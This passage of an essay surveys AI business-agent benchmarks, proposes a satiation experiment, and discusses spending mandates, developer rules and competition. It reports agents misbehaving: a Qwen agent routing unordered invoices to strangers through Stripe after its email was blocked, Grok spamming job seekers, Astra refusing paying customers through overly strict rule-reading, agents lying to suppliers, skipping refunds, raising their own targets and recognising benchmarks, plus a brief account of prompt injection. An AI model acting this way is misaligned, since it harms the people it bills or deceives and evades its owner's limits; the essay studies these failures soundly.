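Opus 4.8 made some money and then eased off, but it may not have been satiated. Its score depended on its final cash, and the rule-based program showed that more was available. Even an agent that cared only about keeping its cushion would have had good reason to keep some customers, because a company without them has no income. Fear of bankruptcy explains the passivity at least as well as satiation does, because bankruptcy ends the run and any further spending brings it closer. The agent may also have been unable to work out why its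 customers were leaving.

### Fifteen businesses and no profit

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test with real money and real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned cold outreach and selling anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

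All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 |

A business that did nothing for the 77 hours would have lost no money and finished first. Astra came closest to doing nothing, spending only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had identified inactivity as the most profitable strategy.

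Astra's conduct only partly fits that description. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the test allowed none, and an agent that had decided to do nothing would not have needed help. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who wanted to pay, whom an agent simply maximising profit would have accepted. Some of its inactivity seems to have come from caution about rules rather than a judgement about its chances of making a profit. None of it looks like satiation, because Astra had earned nothing.

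Fable 5.2 lost money mainly on advertising that brought in too few sales. Its 11 sales earned about $698, or $63 each, and its five businesses lost $1,013 between them, so they must have spent about $1,710. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, against about 4% for a typical human-run business. That implies around 650 clicks, which at 4% would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640, close to breaking even. Better web pages could therefore have put Fable in first place without any change in how much it was trying to earn.

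The ranking also depends heavily on a few results. Fable's funeral-programme business, which took in $338, lost $503. Without it, Fable's average loss falls to about $128. Astra's worst business lost more than four of Fable's five did. Three days is also a short time to judge any new business, because most of the costs come first.

### False invoices and long sleeps

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked Mac mini and the prompt "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Over 72 hours, they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost about $2,800 more.

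The agent based on Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public code repositories. It emailed the owners free reports until its email services blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe, which automatically emails invoices to customers, to deliver its messages. It sent strangers 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, totalling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 sent so many emails to job seekers from an internet forum that one of them started a public thread to complain. It then tried the same invoicing tactic on a smaller scale.

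The Qwen agent's invoices were addressed to real people, not simulated customers, whatever the agent may have believed. They look like accumulation without a limit, which is what the prompt had asked for. The agent also seems to have started sending invoices to get around a blocked mailbox rather than to collect $12,350. Telling the agent how much money was enough would have made no difference here, because it never earned any.

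At the other extreme, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours. Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, suggests how this can happen. The agent took over a working phone app with instructions to grow it as much as possible in 24 hours. It made several good changes to the code, then spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers and didn't find one. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. An agent in that position might well sleep while it waits for replies because it has nothing more useful to do.

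### When an idle agent is satisfied

An idle agent may have enough, expect to lose money by acting, or be stuck. Its bank balance looks the same in all three cases, but a researcher could distinguish them by changing its situation and watching whether it starts work again:

| Why it stopped | A customer offers $200 for an easy job | It loses $1,000 | Advertising becomes profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
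| It has enough | Turns the job down, or doesn't care | Starts again | Stays idle |
| It expects to lose money | Takes the job | Stays idle | Starts again |
| It is stuck | May not respond | Stays idle | Stays idle |

The $1,000 loss has to take the agent below the level it treats as enough, and the agent has to notice the change. The agent also has to be free to accept the offer. Judged by the first test alone, Astra's refusal of paying customers would look like satiation, but Astra was applying the delivery rule too strictly.

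The KellyBench agent that gave up on beating the bookmakers and staked pennies belongs in the second row. Astra probably belongs partly in that row too. Muse and Opus 4.8 could belong in the second row or the third, and it may not be possible to tell which from their logs alone.

### The same shop with a stated amount

None of these business tests gives the agent an amount at which to stop. Vending-Bench 2 would suit such an experiment well, because current models usually make a healthy profit in it and would have time to show what they do afterwards. The shop and the model would stay the same, and only the instructions would change:

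- The agent should maximise its final balance, as now.
- The agent should run the machine well and make a reasonable profit.
- The owner needs $5,000 at the end of the year and has no use for more.
- The agent should maximise its final balance, and similar machines usually finish with about $5,000.

Comparing the first two instructions would show how much of the misconduct depends on the demand for a maximum. The fourth is included because a number in a prompt can influence a model even if nobody calls it a target. Agents that slowed down at $5,000 under both the third and fourth instructions would be responding to the number itself, while agents that slowed down only under the third would be treating $5,000 as enough.

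If GPT-6 Astra earned its usual amount at a constant rate, it would reach $5,000 around day 109, leaving more than eight months to observe what it did next. (Opus 5.5 would get there around day 188.) Because the machine still costs $2 a day, Astra could safely stop around day 121, when it would have about $5,490, enough to cover the remaining fees and still finish with $5,000. A reserve against refunds would justify earning a little more, but fees and refunds wouldn't explain why an agent carried on to $15,000.

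The final balance would be a poor measure of whether an agent had stopped trying to earn more, because the agent might keep filling the machine for people on Bay Street who still want drinks, and its balance would keep rising. A better measure would be what the agent does to increase its profit after it reaches $5,000: how often it haggles, raises prices, looks for new products, withholds refunds or makes false statements to suppliers. These counts should be compared with those for agents under the first instruction that have just reached the same balance, since any agent's behaviour may change as the year goes on. The owner's instructions should also state whether to keep the machine open, so that an agent that closes it isn't disobeying.

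Researchers should also record whether the agent changes the target. The gambling models often raised theirs, and an agent that decides in April that the owner needs $8,000 has not treated $5,000 as enough. A sharp fall in haggling and false statements at $5,000 would be good evidence that a stated amount can restrain an agent that has already done well, though that restraint would not have prevented the lie on day 6.

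According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Ten runs under each of the four instructions would therefore cost about $4,200 or $32,400, which is manageable. It would be harder to deal with models that recognise the benchmark. Fable 5.2 remembered the Vending-Bench paper, and a model that knows the benchmark ranks agents by final balance might treat the owner's $5,000 as part of the test and keep earning. The researchers would need to disguise the shop with new products, a different city and a different daily fee, and check the agents' reasoning for signs that they had recognised it anyway.

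## Limits set by the owner and the pressure of competition

An agent told that $5,000 is enough may keep earning anyway. An owner who doesn't want to depend on its restraint can limit what it is able to do, for example by blocking certain payments, without changing its goal.

### A signed permission to spend

Most payment systems assume that a person is pressing the "buy" button. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases made by an AI agent. It uses *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the owner's absence has four steps:

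1. The agent drafts the conditions for the purchase.
2. The owner reads them on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not by a language model, and signs them.
3. The agent shops. When it finds a basket that meets the conditions, it signs a second mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The seller's software checks the items, and the payment provider's software checks the amount and the payee. If either check fails, the purchase stops.

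AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an order to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. This price limit is an aspiration level, except that the seller's and payment provider's software enforce it.

Suppose the shop's owner signs a mandate that lets the agent buy flour from two named wholesalers, once a week for up to 12 weeks, at no more than $200 a payment. The most the agent can spend is $2,400. If the mandate also sets a total budget of $1,000, the agent can spend no more than that, however badly it behaves. But the budget covers only that mandate, so an owner who signs five like it risks $5,000.

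AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a web page or message takes over an agent's instructions, so it treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker. This is a strong argument for outside limits, because an attacker who takes over a satiated agent can give it a new goal. Its satiation then offers no protection, but the $1,000 budget still limits what it can spend.

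Each kind of limit leaves something open:

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | One enormous purchase | Many small ones |
| Total budget | Spending beyond the total | Wasting the whole total |
| Frequency of payments | Ten orders in two days | One order that is far too big |
| Dates and expiry | Buying after the task is over | A rush before the deadline |
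| Named sellers | Paying strangers | Bad purchases from approved sellers |
| Items and quantities | Goods nobody asked for | The same order again under a new mandate |

A weekly limit would have blocked nine of the ten orders that Mona placed with one supplier in 48 hours. A list of permitted items would have blocked the tinned tomatoes. AP2's rule on quantities is stricter than a cap because the basket has to match the list exactly. If the owner signs for 500 gloves, orders for 3,000 and for 499 both fail.

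None of these limits restricts how an agent brings money in. They would not have stopped the Qwen agent that sent strangers $12,350 in false invoices, because it was not buying anything. They also don't stop an agent from promising to pay later when a supplier delivers now and bills in 30 days.

### Who keeps the count

Software can check a payment against a $200 maximum without any record of earlier payments, but to check it against a $1,000 budget, it needs a reliable running total. According to Farigate's documentation, its mandate-checking software records AP2's budget and frequency limits but does not yet enforce them. An owner who relied on a check like that could, like Mona, have a sensible limit but nobody keeping count.

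According to BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, AP2 also has no way to revoke an agent's authority immediately, so a hijacked agent keeps running until someone notices. BIAN is promoting its own control layer, and its criticism uses AP2's older terms, but the problem matters for any mandate that lasts three months. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish. For weekly flour orders, this could mean 12 signatures instead of one, and an owner who signs that often may stop reading what they sign.

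AP2 also does not currently cover how one agent could pass a mandate to another. There is little practical experience with any of this so far. In July 2026, Lumar, which rates websites' readiness for AI agents, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production deployment by a third party.

### What developers tell their models

An agent that wants more than its mandate allows has a reason to look for ways around the mandate. Developers try to address this with written rules, which they use to shape their models' behavior for every customer.

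Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, and should use the power it has with restraint. This clearly covers an agent that copies itself to a rented server, but it is much less clear that it covers an agent that keeps a small surplus of stock, such as six spare sacks of flour.

Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from before October 2026 barred models from adopting aims of their own such as "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources". This rule applied only to the model's own aims, so an agent that reserves flour from every supplier in town to serve its owner's aim could follow the rule and still accumulate resources.

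The October revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but several changes matter for a shop. Under a new note, models must not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, which covers part of what AP2 leaves out. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. That would rule out the excuse Claude Fable 5 gave itself for skipping a refund, though OpenAI's rules don't bind Anthropic's models.

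The revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. An owner could therefore tell the agent to ignore whether other bakeries run out of flour. This may change little in practice, because users already had a lot of control over side effects.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a guide for models from 2027 onwards. The company is still collecting comments, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This may be the most useful rule for spending limits. If flour costs $210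 and the cap is $200, the agent should return without flour rather than split the order in two to get around the cap.

Written rules are a weaker limit than a payment system that refuses the transaction, because they work only as far as the model follows them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A general document also cannot specify how much flour a particular shop needs.

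### Choosing the amount

Suppose the agent should keep enough cash to pay the shop's bills and hand the rest to the owner. Monthly bills are normally distributed with a mean of $8,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. Each dollar of shortfall costs the shop 20 cents in late fees and emergency borrowing, while each dollar left over costs it 1 cent in lost interest.

This is the newsvendor problem again, with money instead of bread. The critical fraction is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or 0.952, so the reserve should be about $10,500. If the bank then offers an overdraft that costs only 2 cents per dollar, the fraction falls to 0.667 and the reserve should fall to about $8,650, even though the bills haven't changed.

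An owner should therefore write down the formula for the reserve, not just the dollar amount it gives. If every bill rises by 10%, the formula gives a reserve of about $11,550. An agent that still held $10,500 would run short in about 15% of months instead of 5%.

The owner bears the losses from both kinds of mistake, so the owner should decide how serious each one is. Ordinary software can take the bills and prices from the bank's records. The agent can suggest a change to its limit, but a person should approve any increase, because the models in the gambling experiments often raised their own targets. An agent that forecasts next month's bills can also raise its limit by forecasting bigger ones.

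The owner hears about a limit that is too low, because suppliers don't get paid and sandwiches disappear from the menu, but nothing draws attention to one that is too high until the agent makes a large mistake. Since most complaints will be about low limits, limits will probably rise over time. Owners can counter this by regularly checking what the last $100 of spending bought, even when nobody has complained.

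An owner who confuses dollars with cents can also set a limit that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its documentation gives 100.50 as an example, and the example budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. An owner who types 100 for the maximum payment, meaning $100, would block every purchase above $1.

### At the limit

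The instruction "Stop at $10,500" could mean that the agent should stop adding to the reserve, stop trying to increase profit, or close the shop. The owner needs to specify which one they mean and what the agent should do next.

Returning the surplus is often the best choice. Each evening, the bank could move anything above $10,500 to the owner's account. The shop keeps trading, and the agent never has much money to misuse. But if the owner judges the agent by its bank balance, every transfer lowers its score, and the agent has a reason to spend the money before evening, much as the US federal agencies spent theirs before the end of September. To remove that incentive, the owner has to count the returned money in the agent's score.

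Reporting takes almost no time and gives the owner a chance to revise the figure. Asking for permission takes more of the owner's time, so it is worthwhile only for larger decisions. If one order in 50 is a complete waste and answering a question takes $5 of the owner's time, asking is worthwhile for orders above $250, since 0.02 × $250 = $5. This assumes the owner would spot the bad orders. For a $30 order of napkins, accepting an occasional mistake is cheaper.

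### A firm that stops growing

The main objection is competition. Suppose two firms each start with $100 of capital. One reinvests its profits and grows by 8% a year, while the other stops growing at $100 because it considers that enough. After n years, the second firm's share of their combined capital is 1 / (1 + 1.08ⁿ), which is 32% after ten years, 18% after 20 and 9% after 30. On this view, it hardly matters how many firms build agents with a sense of enough, because the others will end up with nearly everything.

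The result depends heavily on the second firm's growth rate being zero. If limits on its agent reduced its growth by one percentage point, to 7% a year, it would still hold 43% after 30 years. The first firm also has to find uses for ten times as much capital. If its growth slows to 2% after the first decade, perhaps because local demand for bread has been met, the second firm holds 24% even with no growth.

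The second firm still has its $100, and whether a smaller share is dangerous depends on the business. If the larger rival can bake more cheaply and cuts the price of a loaf from $2 to $1.80, a shop whose loaves cost $1.90 to make will have to close. If size brings no such advantage, the small shop can carry on indefinitely.

### What markets select for

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms can't know which decision will maximise profit, so the market selects among firms by their results, whether those came from foresight or luck. His test for survival was making a positive profit, not the largest possible one, although the paper is often remembered as an argument that only maximisers survive. A firm has to do well enough against its actual rivals. A limited agent can pass that test, but it gets harder as its rivals improve.

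In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that selection favours profit-maximising firms if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. When firms can also raise money from investors, selection may not favour them, because growth then depends on where investors put their money as well as on how much each firm retains.

*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) studies investors instead of firms. If investors can trade on every possible outcome and total wealth is bounded, their long-run survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, but not on their attitude to risk.

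Suppose two investors with logarithmic payoffs start with equal wealth. Anna keeps 96% of her wealth each year and spends the rest, while Ben keeps 92%. If both have accurate beliefs, Ben's wealth relative to Anna's falls by about 4% a year, and after 30 years he holds about 22% of the total. Now suppose they can also bet each year on an event with a probability of one-half, but Anna believes its probability is 70%. If the event happens in 15 of the 30 years, Anna ends up with about 21% of the total.

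Saving more doesn't help an investor whose forecasts are bad enough. Poor forecasting was the main reason the LLM football-betting agents in KellyBench lost money. An agent without limits that forecast as poorly would be no great threat to a modest competitor.

The 2006 result requires that investors can trade on every outcome. If they can't, those with accurate beliefs may be the ones who disappear. The proof also assumes that every investor always wants more, so it doesn't strictly cover an agent with a satiation point. If such an agent stopped accumulating, its share of wealth would presumably shrink like that of a very impatient investor, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

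### Limited agents in growing firms

The best-supported reply to the competitive objection is that a firm can grow without an insatiable agent, because the owner can open a second shop and give each shop's agent its own limits. Liu and colleagues' agents solved more tasks once software blocked purchases that would have exceeded their budgets. GPT-6 Astra topped the September ranking in Vending-Bench without any reported lies. Neither result shows that a cap on profit has no downside, but both suggest that some limits make an agent more competitive.

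Another reply is that the surplus can go to the owner. If the firm that stopped at $100 still earns 8%, it can pay its owner $8 a year. An owner who invests those payments elsewhere at 8% has about $1,006 after 30 years, including the firm, which is the same as the owner of the growing firm has. If the payments earn 4% instead, the total is about $549, or 35% of the two owners' joint wealth. This argument rests on arithmetic and depends on the owner having somewhere good to invest the money. Vending-Bench doesn't test whether LLM agents would reliably hand over a surplus.

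Finally, a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage. If both firms must stop at $100, each keeps half. The evidence from agents mostly shows how such arrangements fail without enforcement. A single selfish newcomer weakened the agreements in the simulated fishing lake, and one vending agent undercut a price floor as soon as the others had accepted it. The rule would also have to come from a public authority, because rivals that agree among themselves to sell less are forming a cartel.

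Some limits don't need a common rule because competition already rewards them. Ordering 105 loaves instead of 143, for example, raises the shop's own profit. Leaving some flour for the other bakeries, however, makes the shop's own supply slightly less certain and mostly benefits its rivals. Competition will put the most pressure on limits like this, and the revised Model Spec allows users to override the principle that covers them.
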